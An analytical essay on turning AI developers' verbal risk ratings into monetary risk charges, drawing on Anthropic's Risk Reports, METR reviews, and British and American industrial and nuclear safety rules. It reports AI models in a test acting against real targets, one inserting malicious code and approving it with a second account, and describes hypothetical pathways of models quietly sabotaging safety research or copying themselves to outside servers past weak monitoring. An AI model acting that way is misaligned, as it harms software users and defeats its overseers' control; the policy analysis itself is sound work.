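### The levels in Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers four threats. One is sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, making a later catastrophe more likely. Another is automated research, which could speed up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power or puts dangerous systems beyond control. The other two are known chemical and biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups, and new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

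Anthropic published a second report in August. Its ratings for the four threats were as follows.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, renamed misalignment in August | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible; later revised to low | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

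The February summary gives no probabilities for these levels. If "low" means a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that kills a million people, the expected loss is $142 million, but if it means 1 in 100, the loss is $142 billion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and says he would lean towards "medium" for misalignment.

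The February discussion of sabotage includes one figure of roughly the right kind. Anthropic prioritizes scenarios in which AI models raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms. A 50% increase from a likelihood of 1%, for example, would add half a percentage point. But Anthropic offers the figure as an illustration and doesn't give the starting likelihood or the chance that the sabotage would happen. A company would need both to calculate how much risk a decision adds.

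Anthropic uses chains much like the one above, but with ratings of "strong", "moderate" and "weak" instead of probabilities. It describes eight pathways to catastrophe and rates how often a model would need to misbehave, how difficult the actions would be, and how strongly various obstacles would prevent them. In one pathway, a model quietly does poor work on safety research. Each act would be easy, but the model would have to do it very often. Anthropic relies mostly on evidence that the model isn't inclined to do this, and considers its monitoring a weak protection. In another pathway, a model copies itself to an outside server, which would take only a few actions, but very difficult ones.

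The August report comes closer to a calculation. Anthropic divides the main part of the misalignment risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. As Mowshowitz recounts, it then breaks each kind into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm which nobody prevents. In symbols,

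Risk = the sum over each kind of p × h × u

This has the same structure as a risk charge, but the inputs are again words rather than numbers. In its section headings, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates widespread severe misalignment as "very unlikely" and describes the resulting harm as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can't multiply these phrases to check whether the result is "low".

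Even so, Mowshowitz found what looks like an arithmetical mistake. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, yet suggests that its arguments as a whole probably support an overall rating of "very low". The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Anthropic settled on "low" overall, so the final rating was consistent, but its staff would have been more likely to notice the problem if they had used numbers.

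Anthropic acknowledges that many of the claims in its argument would fail if the first one did, which is that its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving in secret. A mistake there would raise several factors at once, so the worst case, in which all the errors multiply, is more relevant than the milder case in which they cancel.

### Why the levels changed

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content, describes the main incident. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with normal safeguards removed and internet access enabled. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets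 outside the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to approve the change.

Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts and thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low", but it moved the rating to "low" as a precaution. That was reasonable, though it is hard to tell from the labels how much the incident changed the company's view. A move from 1 in 100,000 to either 2 or 50 in 100,000 could be described as going from "very low" to "low", yet the first would double a risk charge and the second would multiply it by fifty.

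The rating for known weapons changed because a safeguard had been off. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block answers about biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access during that time. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of suspicious requests, so nobody noticed. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, found no worrying misuse, and revised its February rating to "low".

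In the worked chain, this would be a mistake in b, the chance of getting past the safeguards. This factor is supposed to be one of the easier ones to estimate because the company controls the safeguards and can test them. Anthropic's analysts could have measured the filters perfectly in February and still got b wrong for 133 million exchanges on which the filters were not running. A realistic estimate of b has to include the chance that the company's own safeguards are misconfigured.

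Cyberattacks have no rating of their own in either report, even though they were the main reason for the change in August. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with cyber risk in practice, even if it is not catastrophic enough on its own. Leaving cyber risk out of a sum of risk charges would mean charging nothing for it.

The risk a decision adds is the difference between two risk levels, and verbal ratings are especially poor at showing differences. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind and a trial run, concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This gives the direction of the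 change but not its size. One version of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 describes alignment risk as remaining "very low", while an otherwise identical sentence in another version describes it as remaining "low".

Anthropic also concluded in February that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying at the frontier lets it do beneficial things such as developing safety practices. This may be right, but the summary describes the risk level in words and the benefits as a list of activities, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has no figures to check.

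### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers base their policies on capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI judges whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and each level requires certain safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. It defines some of them by whether a model would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which is close to the idea of a risk increment, but it does not require a numerical estimate.

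A threshold is easier to apply than a probability, and it can trigger safeguards before people agree on the odds of a disaster, but it is much less useful for pricing risk. A model just below the threshold may pose almost the same risk as one just above it, while the risks of two models below it may differ by a factor of a hundred. Anthropic also uses thresholds, and judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the one for new biological weapons. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A risk charge would rise smoothly as a model approached the threshold.

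### What METR found when it checked

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In its most critical review, METR (2026) found that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and wording, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that Anthropic considered only whether AI could automate research completely, even though AI that made research much faster could contribute to the same danger.

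METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic changed its report in response to the review, but METR still considered the support inadequate in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

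In a March review, METR (2026) similarly agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. One worry was that the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

A company deciding whether to release a model does not have this last piece of evidence. It can learn from cautious early releases and from similar older models, but the best evidence that a release was safe comes afterwards. METR's agreement with both ratings therefore supports internal pricing less than it first appears to.

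METR's most detailed work estimates how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The company's policy sets an early-warning threshold at twice the rate of progress from before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

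Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the rate since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had passed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

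These evaluators had access to internal data and were measuring something already happening, but the top of their range was more than double the bottom. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Calculating the added risk would also require an estimate of how much an acceleration in research raises the probability of a catastrophe, and there is far less evidence for that.

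For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would operate without permission.

### Methods that produce numbers

Researchers outside the companies have used the chain method to produce numerical estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Experts estimated ranges for these factors based on an AI model's scores on standard hacking tests, and the researchers also asked language models to act as experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and combined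 them to produce a distribution of outcomes.

The link to test scores is the most useful part for a developer, because the developer has the scores before release. It could enter the scores for its old and new models and subtract the first risk estimate from the second. However, the method relies on expert opinion to translate test scores into the success of real attacks, so two companies with different experts could get quite different estimates of the added risk from the same model. Cyberattacks are also easier to estimate because thousands happen every year. There would be much less data for applying the same method to a biological attack that kills a million people.

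Experts can also estimate the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed experts in biology and biosecurity, as well as forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

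The experts gave a probability with and without the change, which is unusually close to what a company needs to set a risk charge. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, or about $17 billion at the American value of a statistical life. But this is the effect of the capability existing anywhere in the world. A single developer would have to work out its own share, and a month's delay would account for only a small part of that share.

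Forecasts have two other weaknesses. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so by the time the institute published the study. Experts also disagree. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues asked specialists and skilled forecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3% and the median forecaster said 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A company's risk charge could differ by a factor of about eight depending on which group it hired.

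Both methods assume that somebody has thought of the right events. *Dark Speculation* (2025), by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, starts from the worry that nobody has, because people tend to imagine disasters like past ones. In its method, one group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might stop it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each kind of event would occur and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine these estimates into a distribution of losses.

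The underlying mathematics treats catastrophes as sudden jumps that arrive at random and vary in size. In the simplest case, the expected annual loss is each event's rate multiplied by its average damage, summed over all the stories. A developer could ask the underwriters to price the same stories twice, once assuming it releases now and once assuming it waits. The difference would be the risk charge. Deaths would not need a separate calculation if the underwriters had included them in the damage.

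Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is a good idea, because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story tend to find it likely, even though a detailed story is always less probable than a vague one that includes it. The method would probably help a company find chains it had missed. But underwriters usually work from records of past claims, which don't exist for most of these events, so an underwriter's figure for a wholly new event may be no more accurate than anybody else's.

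### Absolute and marginal risk

All of these methods need a baseline, and the choice can change the answer from hundreds of millions of dollars to zero. Marginal risk is what a developer's systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the developer's systems pose after safeguards, regardless of what other developers do.

Suppose five developers have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. The annual probability of the million-death attack is 1 in 100,000 if none of the models is available and 3 in 100,000 if at least one is. Together, the models add 2 in 100,000, or 20 expected deaths a year, valued at $284 million.

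If any one developer withdrew its model, the attacker would use one of the other four, and the expected number of deaths would still be 20. All five developers therefore calculate a marginal risk of zero and charge themselves nothing.

The same reasoning discourages safeguards. If one developer spends $10 million on a perfect filter, the attacker goes elsewhere and the developer earns no credit. If all five did it, they would spend $50 million and avert $284 million of expected harm. Each company's calculation is correct, but the combined result is much worse than if each had ignored the others.

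Counting absolute risk avoids this, but each of the five developers would charge itself the full $284 million, for a total of $1.42 billion, or five times the harm. This method could also lead a careful company to withhold a model that gives attackers nothing they can't already get, and so lose customers to less careful competitors.

One way to make the charges add up to the total is to average each developer's added risk over every order in which they might have released. Whoever goes first adds the whole risk, and the others add none. Each has a one-in-five chance of being first, so each pays a fifth, or $56.8 million. Economists call this the Shapley value. It divides responsibility fairly, but it isn't a forecast of what one company's decision will change.

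Marginal risk is the right starting point for a single release, provided that the company accounts for how its competitors may change. A release may push a rival to launch early or drop a safeguard, and the resulting risk counts toward the release's marginal risk. Competitors may also improve their safeguards later. A model that added no risk when four others were equally easy to abuse becomes the attacker's best option once those four are fixed, so the company would need to recalculate the charge.

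Anthropic reports both kinds of risk, but it defines absolute risk differently, as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. This is a useful check because a company can't pass it by pointing to a developer with worse ones. In February, Anthropic rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" on both measures. When ratings are this broad, the choice of baseline may not visibly change them, even when it would change a dollar figure enormously. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One condition is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but several companies could each meet that condition in turn while standards fell.

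A developer would do best to calculate the marginal figure, including its competitors' likely reactions, and show the absolute figure next to it. Where the marginal figure is close to zero only because others are careless, the developer could still charge itself for a share of the risk. This would cost it something, and an internal policy can't make its competitors do the same.

### What the estimate can be used for

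An estimate of added risk that could be wrong by a factor of ten is still good enough for some decisions. The best example is choosing between safeguards that act on the same chain of events.

Suppose one project costs $5 million and would cut the share of groups that get help from 25% to 15%. Another costs $1 million and would cut it from 25% to 21%. The first removes two percentage points per million dollars and the second removes four, so the company should fund the second first. If ten times as many groups are trying as the analysts thought, the value of both projects rises tenfold and their order stays the same. To rank the projects, the company needs to know how well each safeguard works, which it can test, but it doesn't need to know how many terrorists there are.

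In this example, the company should probably fund both projects. Considered separately, they are worth $142 million and about $57 million on the original estimates, and each would still be worth more than it costs even if those figures were ten times too high.

Ranking works less well across different chains. If the company compares a filter against biological weapons with a monitor for sabotage by its own models, the errors no longer cancel, because the filter's value depends on the number of terrorist groups and the monitor's depends on the models' tendency to misbehave. If either estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the order could easily reverse.

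Deciding whether to release is even harder. If the charge in the worked chain is ten times too high, the company should release now instead of waiting. For a delay that costs $100 million, the break-even increase in risk is about 7 in a million, and no method described here can reliably distinguish that from 3 or 30 in a million.

Some release decisions are clear even if the estimated charge is wrong by a factor of ten. If the month's delay would cost only $5 million, the company should wait. If it would cost $5 billion, this charge would not justify waiting, though a fixed limit on risk might. In closer cases, the company should ask what it would learn from the month of testing. If the testers would find out whether the real chance of getting past the safeguards is 5% or 60%, the delay has a value that the $142 million charge does not include.

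## How hazardous industries weigh safety against cost

Chemical plants, pipelines and nuclear reactors also carry a small chance of accidents that would kill many people. Their owners have had decades to work out how much to spend on reducing this risk, and regulators in Britain and the United States have given them rules for deciding. Both countries' rules use the probability of an accident multiplied by the value of the harm, much as a risk charge does, but they differ in what the company must do with the result.

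### The duty to do what is reasonably practicable

The British rule comes from the case of a Mr Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed in a coal mine. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to secure the roof and sides of every such roadway. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable", as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains.

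In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Court of Appeal decided what "reasonably practicable" meant. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out the precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, because a British company may have to take a precaution even if it costs twice as much as its benefits are worth.

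The same duty now appears throughout British workplace safety law, including the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* presumes that the company will take the precaution. Most companies never calculate costs and benefits, because they can satisfy the duty by following established good practice. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, HSE expects the company to follow whatever existing practice applies, look for further measures, and adopt them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

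An AI developer under this duty would have to do the extra month of safeguard testing in the release example unless it could prove that the month would cost far too much.

### A chemical plant and a pipeline

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft for inspectors, works through the example of a chemical plant that has a 1-in-100,000 chance of exploding each year and will run for 25 years.

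| Harm from one explosion | Number | Value of each | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1.25 million | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

Eliminating the risk is therefore worth £8,200. HSE multiplies this by a gross disproportion factor, which it thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 here, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

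That is a small sum for a plant that could kill 20 people. The values are old. HSE's current figure in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2.264 million per workplace death, which would raise the first row to £11,320. Employers bear only about £111,200 of the cost of each death, or 5%. An owner who counted only that share would value removing the risk of all 20 deaths at £556.

The low totals also show how easily intuition can mislead when no probability is given. HSE calls it "obviously proportionate" to spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. If that explosion were as unlikely as the one in the table, preventing the deaths would be worth about £85,000 at the current value. Applying a factor of 10 would raise that to about £850,000, which is still less than £1 million.

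The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how large the factor should be, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from the factors in its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), the pipeline operators' trade association, UKOPA, recommends a factor of 10 unless a company already has its own.

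UKOPA illustrates the rule with fictional figures for a high-pressure pipeline through a suburb. Patrolling it twice a week would cost an extra £2,700 a year and cut expected casualties from 4.41 to 1.77 per 10,000 years, which works out to £10.23 million per casualty prevented. UKOPA values a prevented death at £2.5 million, so the cost is 4.1 times the benefit. The patrols would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but an operator required to spend up to 10 times the benefit has to do more to reduce the risk. In a rural example, replacing the pipe with a thicker one costs 24.9 times the benefit, so the operator can refuse.

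The British value per death is £2.264 million, or about $3 million at $1.30 to the pound, compared with the American $14.2 million. With a factor of 10, however, a British company may have to spend about $30 million to prevent one death, roughly twice the American figure. A developer that copied the British value without the factor could therefore spend far less on safety than the British rule may require.

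In the release example, the factor turns a charge of $142 million into a spending limit of $1.42 billion. The developer would then wait a month at a cost of $100 million even if its estimate of the added risk were ten times too high. Using a factor makes sense when the probability estimates are poor, because overestimating the risk and underestimating it are unlikely to be equally bad.

### How inspectors check the sums

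HSE's checklist includes rules against overstating the cost of a precaution. A company that shuts down production to install a safeguard can count the sales it loses for good, but if the sales are only delayed, it can count only the interest and some extra operating costs. Savings from the safeguard, such as avoided repairs, reduce its cost.

This would matter a great deal for the month's delay. Part of the $100 million would be sales that the developer makes a month later, and part would be sales to customers who leave for a competitor and don't come back. Only the second part is mostly a real sacrifice, but a finance team has little reason to separate the two unless someone requires it to.

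HSE also resolves uncertainty in favour of the safeguard. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three and the company has not used the most cautious value, a cost less than three times the limit is not a compelling reason to refuse the safeguard. The four-step estimate of the risk from a release could be wrong by a combined factor of about nine. By the same principle, a developer using its middle estimate would have a convincing case for releasing early only if a delay cost more than nine times the limit.

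The UK's Health and Safety Executive discounts health and safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year and costs at 3.5%, because it assumes that people value safety more as they get richer. A £1 million safety benefit in 25 years is worth about £690,000 today at 1.5%, but about £420,000 at 3.5%.

A company can't rely on the cost-benefit calculation alone, or use it to justify ignoring good practice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, does not consider whether a company can afford a measure, so a struggling start-up would have to take the same precautions as a rich competitor.

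### The limit above which cost is no defence

A company can weigh cost against safety only if the risk is below an upper limit; otherwise it must reduce the risk or stop the activity. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets this limit at a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of death for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It regards annual risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, provided that the company follows good practice.

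HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document covering major chemical sites, told inspectors that companies whose risks exceed the limit must act "almost irrespective of cost". The disproportion factor in the earlier arithmetic then becomes very high or infinite. UKOPA allows for exceptional reasons, so even this limit is not absolute.

Limits on the risk to each person don't work well for catastrophes. If every American faced a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of dying in the same disaster, nobody's risk would exceed the public limit, yet the expected toll would be 34,000 deaths a year.

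For this reason HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an accident killing 50 or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The chemical-site guidance extends the limit along a line on which the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)

Here F(N) is the highest tolerable annual frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. For 100 deaths it is 1 in 10,000.

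Extending this line to a million deaths, a scale HSE did not design it for, gives a limit of 1 in 100 million a year. In the release example, the model adds 2.5 in 100,000 to the annual probability of a million-death attack if the company releases now, and 1.5 in 100,000 if it waits. Both figures are over a thousand times the extended limit. A developer that adopted the limit could not release the model under either option, so it would not need a shadow price for this decision.

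In practice HSE was less strict. Its policy was not to force chemical sites to reduce risk when the only problem was the number of people a single accident could kill. Instead, it asked the companies running these sites to make low-cost improvements voluntarily and to consider safer designs when the plant wore out.

### Whether deaths in one accident should count for more

A company could also demand more spending per life when one accident might kill many people. It would replace the expected number of deaths with

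Weighted harm = the sum over accidents of f × Nᵃ

where f is each accident's frequency, N is its death toll, and a is greater than 1. With a at 1.4, for instance, an accident that kills 100 people counts as about 630 deaths. An accident that kills a million counts as about 250 million, which would raise the developer's charge from $142 million to about $36 billion.

Large accidents cause harm beyond the deaths. The Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, for example, killed about 30 people and led to a public inquiry and major costs for the regulator (HSE, 2025). HSE distinguishes societal risk (how often accidents happen and how many people they kill) from societal concern, which includes public outcry and political reaction. Companies weigh only societal risk when they decide on a precaution, while HSE considers societal concern when it writes the rules.

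The chemical-site guidance originally used an index that gave extra weight to large accidents. HSE later switched to unweighted expected deaths because research had questioned the weighting. The change was probably right, because a company with a fixed budget would prevent fewer deaths in total if it gave large accidents much more weight, and people at risk from small accidents would have reason to object.

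HSE still allows a milder adjustment through the disproportion factor, which can rise when an accident would be severe. The suggested maximum of 10 limits this adjustment, whereas Nᵃ keeps growing with the number of deaths, up to the whole population. A developer that thinks mass death is worse than the same number of separate deaths would do better to raise its disproportion factor openly than to choose an exponent.

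### The American price of radiation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts its price on radiation instead of on deaths. Its unit is the person-rem, which is one rem of radiation dose received by one person, or a thousandth of a rem received by each of a thousand people. The NRC (2022) values each person-rem at $5,200, in 2014 dollars. It gets this by multiplying a $9.0 million value of a statistical life by a 5.8-in-10,000 chance that a person-rem causes a fatal cancer:

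$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220, rounded to $5,200

The NRC set the earlier figure of $2,000 in 1995, using a $3 million value of life and a slightly higher cancer risk, and kept it there while other agencies raised their values of life. As a result, its analyses undervalued the health benefit of every safeguard for years. A company could avoid this by tying its price for catastrophic risk to a published figure that somebody else updates.

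Until 1995, the NRC used $1,000 per person-rem to cover all harm outside the plant, including contaminated property. It then limited the price to health effects and counted property damage separately. This is a better method, because wind and rain can contaminate a great deal of land without giving many people a large dose. A company that priced only deaths would have seen no reason to prevent the 2005 explosion at Britain's Buncefield oil depot, which killed nobody but caused losses of about £894 million, according to *Modelling the human and economic costs of major industrial accidents*.

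### The most a nuclear safeguard could be worth

When the owner of an American reactor applies to renew its licence, the NRC considers whether further safeguards against severe accidents would be worth their cost. The analysis begins with an upper bound: the value of a perfect safeguard that eliminated every severe accident. Anything that costs more than this drops out immediately. In simplified form,

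Maximum benefit = f × (5,200 × D + P + S) × A

Here f is the annual frequency of a severe accident, D is the public's total dose in person-rem, P is property damage outside the plant, and S is the cost at the plant, such as cleanup and replacement power. A converts a yearly amount over the reactor's remaining life into its present value.

In an example with invented numbers, a reactor has 20 years left to run and a 1-in-50,000 chance of a severe accident each year. The accident would expose the public to 1 million person-rem, which comes to $5.2 billion at the NRC's price. It would also cause $5 billion of property damage outside the plant and $3 billion of costs inside it. The total is $13.2 billion, so the expected loss is $264,000 a year. At a 7% discount rate, 20 years of that loss has a present value of about $2.8 million.

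So the owner can reject any safeguard that costs more than $2.8 million without studying it further. A backup pump that cut the accident frequency by a quarter would be worth $700,000, which would justify its $200,000 cost. Real analyses repeat this calculation for many kinds of accident and add up the results.

An upper bound saves work, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of f. If the analysts had considered failures inside the plant but left out earthquakes and floods, and these together were just as likely to cause an accident, the true maximum would be $5.6 million. The owner would have rejected every safeguard costing between the original bound and $5.6 million without studying it further.

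### The dispute over filters after Fukushima

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan involved boiling-water reactors with Mark I containment, which many American plants also use. Containment is the sealed structure around the reactor. If pressure inside it rises too far, operators can open a vent to keep it from bursting, but the gas they let out may be radioactive. An industry engineer explained in Power Magazine that delays in opening the vents at Fukushima led to hydrogen explosions.

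In March 2012 the NRC ordered owners of Mark I reactors, and of the similar Mark II type, to install reliable vents, but it did not require the vents to work in a severe accident. NRC staff then gave the commissioners four options (NRC, 2012): keep the existing order, require vents that would work in a severe accident, add filters to catch radioactive material, or set a performance goal and let owners choose how to meet it.

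The NRC staff recommended filters even though the benefits they could put a dollar value on fell short of the cost, which the NRC estimated at up to $15 million and others at $30 million or more. They based their case on "the combination of quantitative and qualitative factors", in a passage the campaign group Pilgrim Watch quoted with approval. The staff also thought filters would bring the most regulatory certainty and the quickest results, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*.

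The hypothetical reactor shows why the numbers came out that way. Over 20 years, a filter that prevented 90% of the harm outside the plant but none of the cost inside it would be worth about $1.9 million, far less than $15 million. At the $2,000 dose price still in force in 2012, it would be worth about $1.3 million.

The filter also would not have made a meltdown less likely or saved the reactor. Its whole benefit would have gone to people living nearby, so a company considering only its own finances would not have bought one.

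On March 19, 2013, the NRC commissioners required vents that could work in a severe accident but put off deciding whether to require filters. They gave the staff a year to produce a technical evaluation for a possible rule, as ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reported. The industry's trade body praised the delay. Chairwoman Allison Macfarlane was the only commissioner to support the staff's recommendation, according to Common Dreams' *Nuclear regulator majority vote disregards agency staff safety recommendation* (2013).

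The majority had some good reasons. The NRC's own advisory committee preferred the performance goal, and the industry had studied other, possibly cheaper ways to hold back radioactive material. The commissioners also told the staff to seek guidance on how to use qualitative factors, since a regulator that can cite unmeasured benefits whenever the measured ones fall short of the costs doesn't really have a cost-benefit test. In 2015 they ended work on a filter rule without requiring filters.

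The weakness in their position is that the qualitative factors partly allowed for doubt about the numbers. With the invented figures and the $5,200 price, the filter breaks even if severe accidents happen about once in 6,500 reactor-years instead of once in 50,000. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had severe accidents at three sites: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. American owners could fairly reply that their reactors were safer than Chernobyl's and had improved since Three Mile Island, but a tenfold gap between the modelled and actual accident rates deserves some weight.

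The British rule would have handled this doubt by multiplying the filter's estimated benefit. With a multiplier of 10, the owner of the invented reactor would have to spend up to about $19 million on a filter whose benefit is valued at $1.9 million, so it would have to buy one priced at $15 million. The multiplier covers some of what the NRC's staff left to qualitative factors, and a company can see it in advance.

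### Britain's complaint about too much caution

The British system has the opposite problem, at least in nuclear power. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, called for radical changes to nuclear regulation. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the review found that the ALARP duty "sometimes functions as a ratchet", requiring ever-lower risks even when the benefits are negligible.

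An explicit price can restrain safety spending as well as increase it. The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), singled out the guidance on radiation from nuclear sites. That guidance sets a target for the public of 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The target dose equals 0.002 rem, and at the American price, avoiding it is worth about $10 per person. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, it would be hard to justify spending more than about $100 a year for each person exposed to remove that dose entirely.

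The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry. This would settle a long-running uncertainty, since a 2011 judgment in Britain's highest court had called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). By the end of September 2026, some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*).

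Critics in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) argue that the government is playing down safety risks and has assumed the benefits of deregulation without evidence. They may be right about particular reforms, but an unwritten factor is hard to defend, because inspectors can let it creep upwards and companies can argue it back down. An AI developer that uses such a factor should set its value before knowing which release it will delay.

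### Failure data, shared models and inspectors

Pipeline operators can count leaks per kilometre, and reactor owners can count how often pumps and valves fail. Engineers use these failure rates to estimate the probability of a rare accident that requires several failures at once. AI developers have comparable data for only some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, such as how often testers get past a safeguard. Unlike equipment failures, attacks on AI systems are also deliberately aimed at the weakest point.

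Nuclear analysts have less of an advantage over AI developers when they estimate the risk of the worst accidents. Too few meltdowns have occurred to check a reactor model closely, and the nuclear industry's estimates have been contested for that reason. But nuclear analysts share a method, so when the NRC's staff and the industry disagreed about filters, they could argue about the same accident sequences and the same price per unit of radiation dose. AI developers' verbal risk ratings don't give them a similar shared basis for argument.

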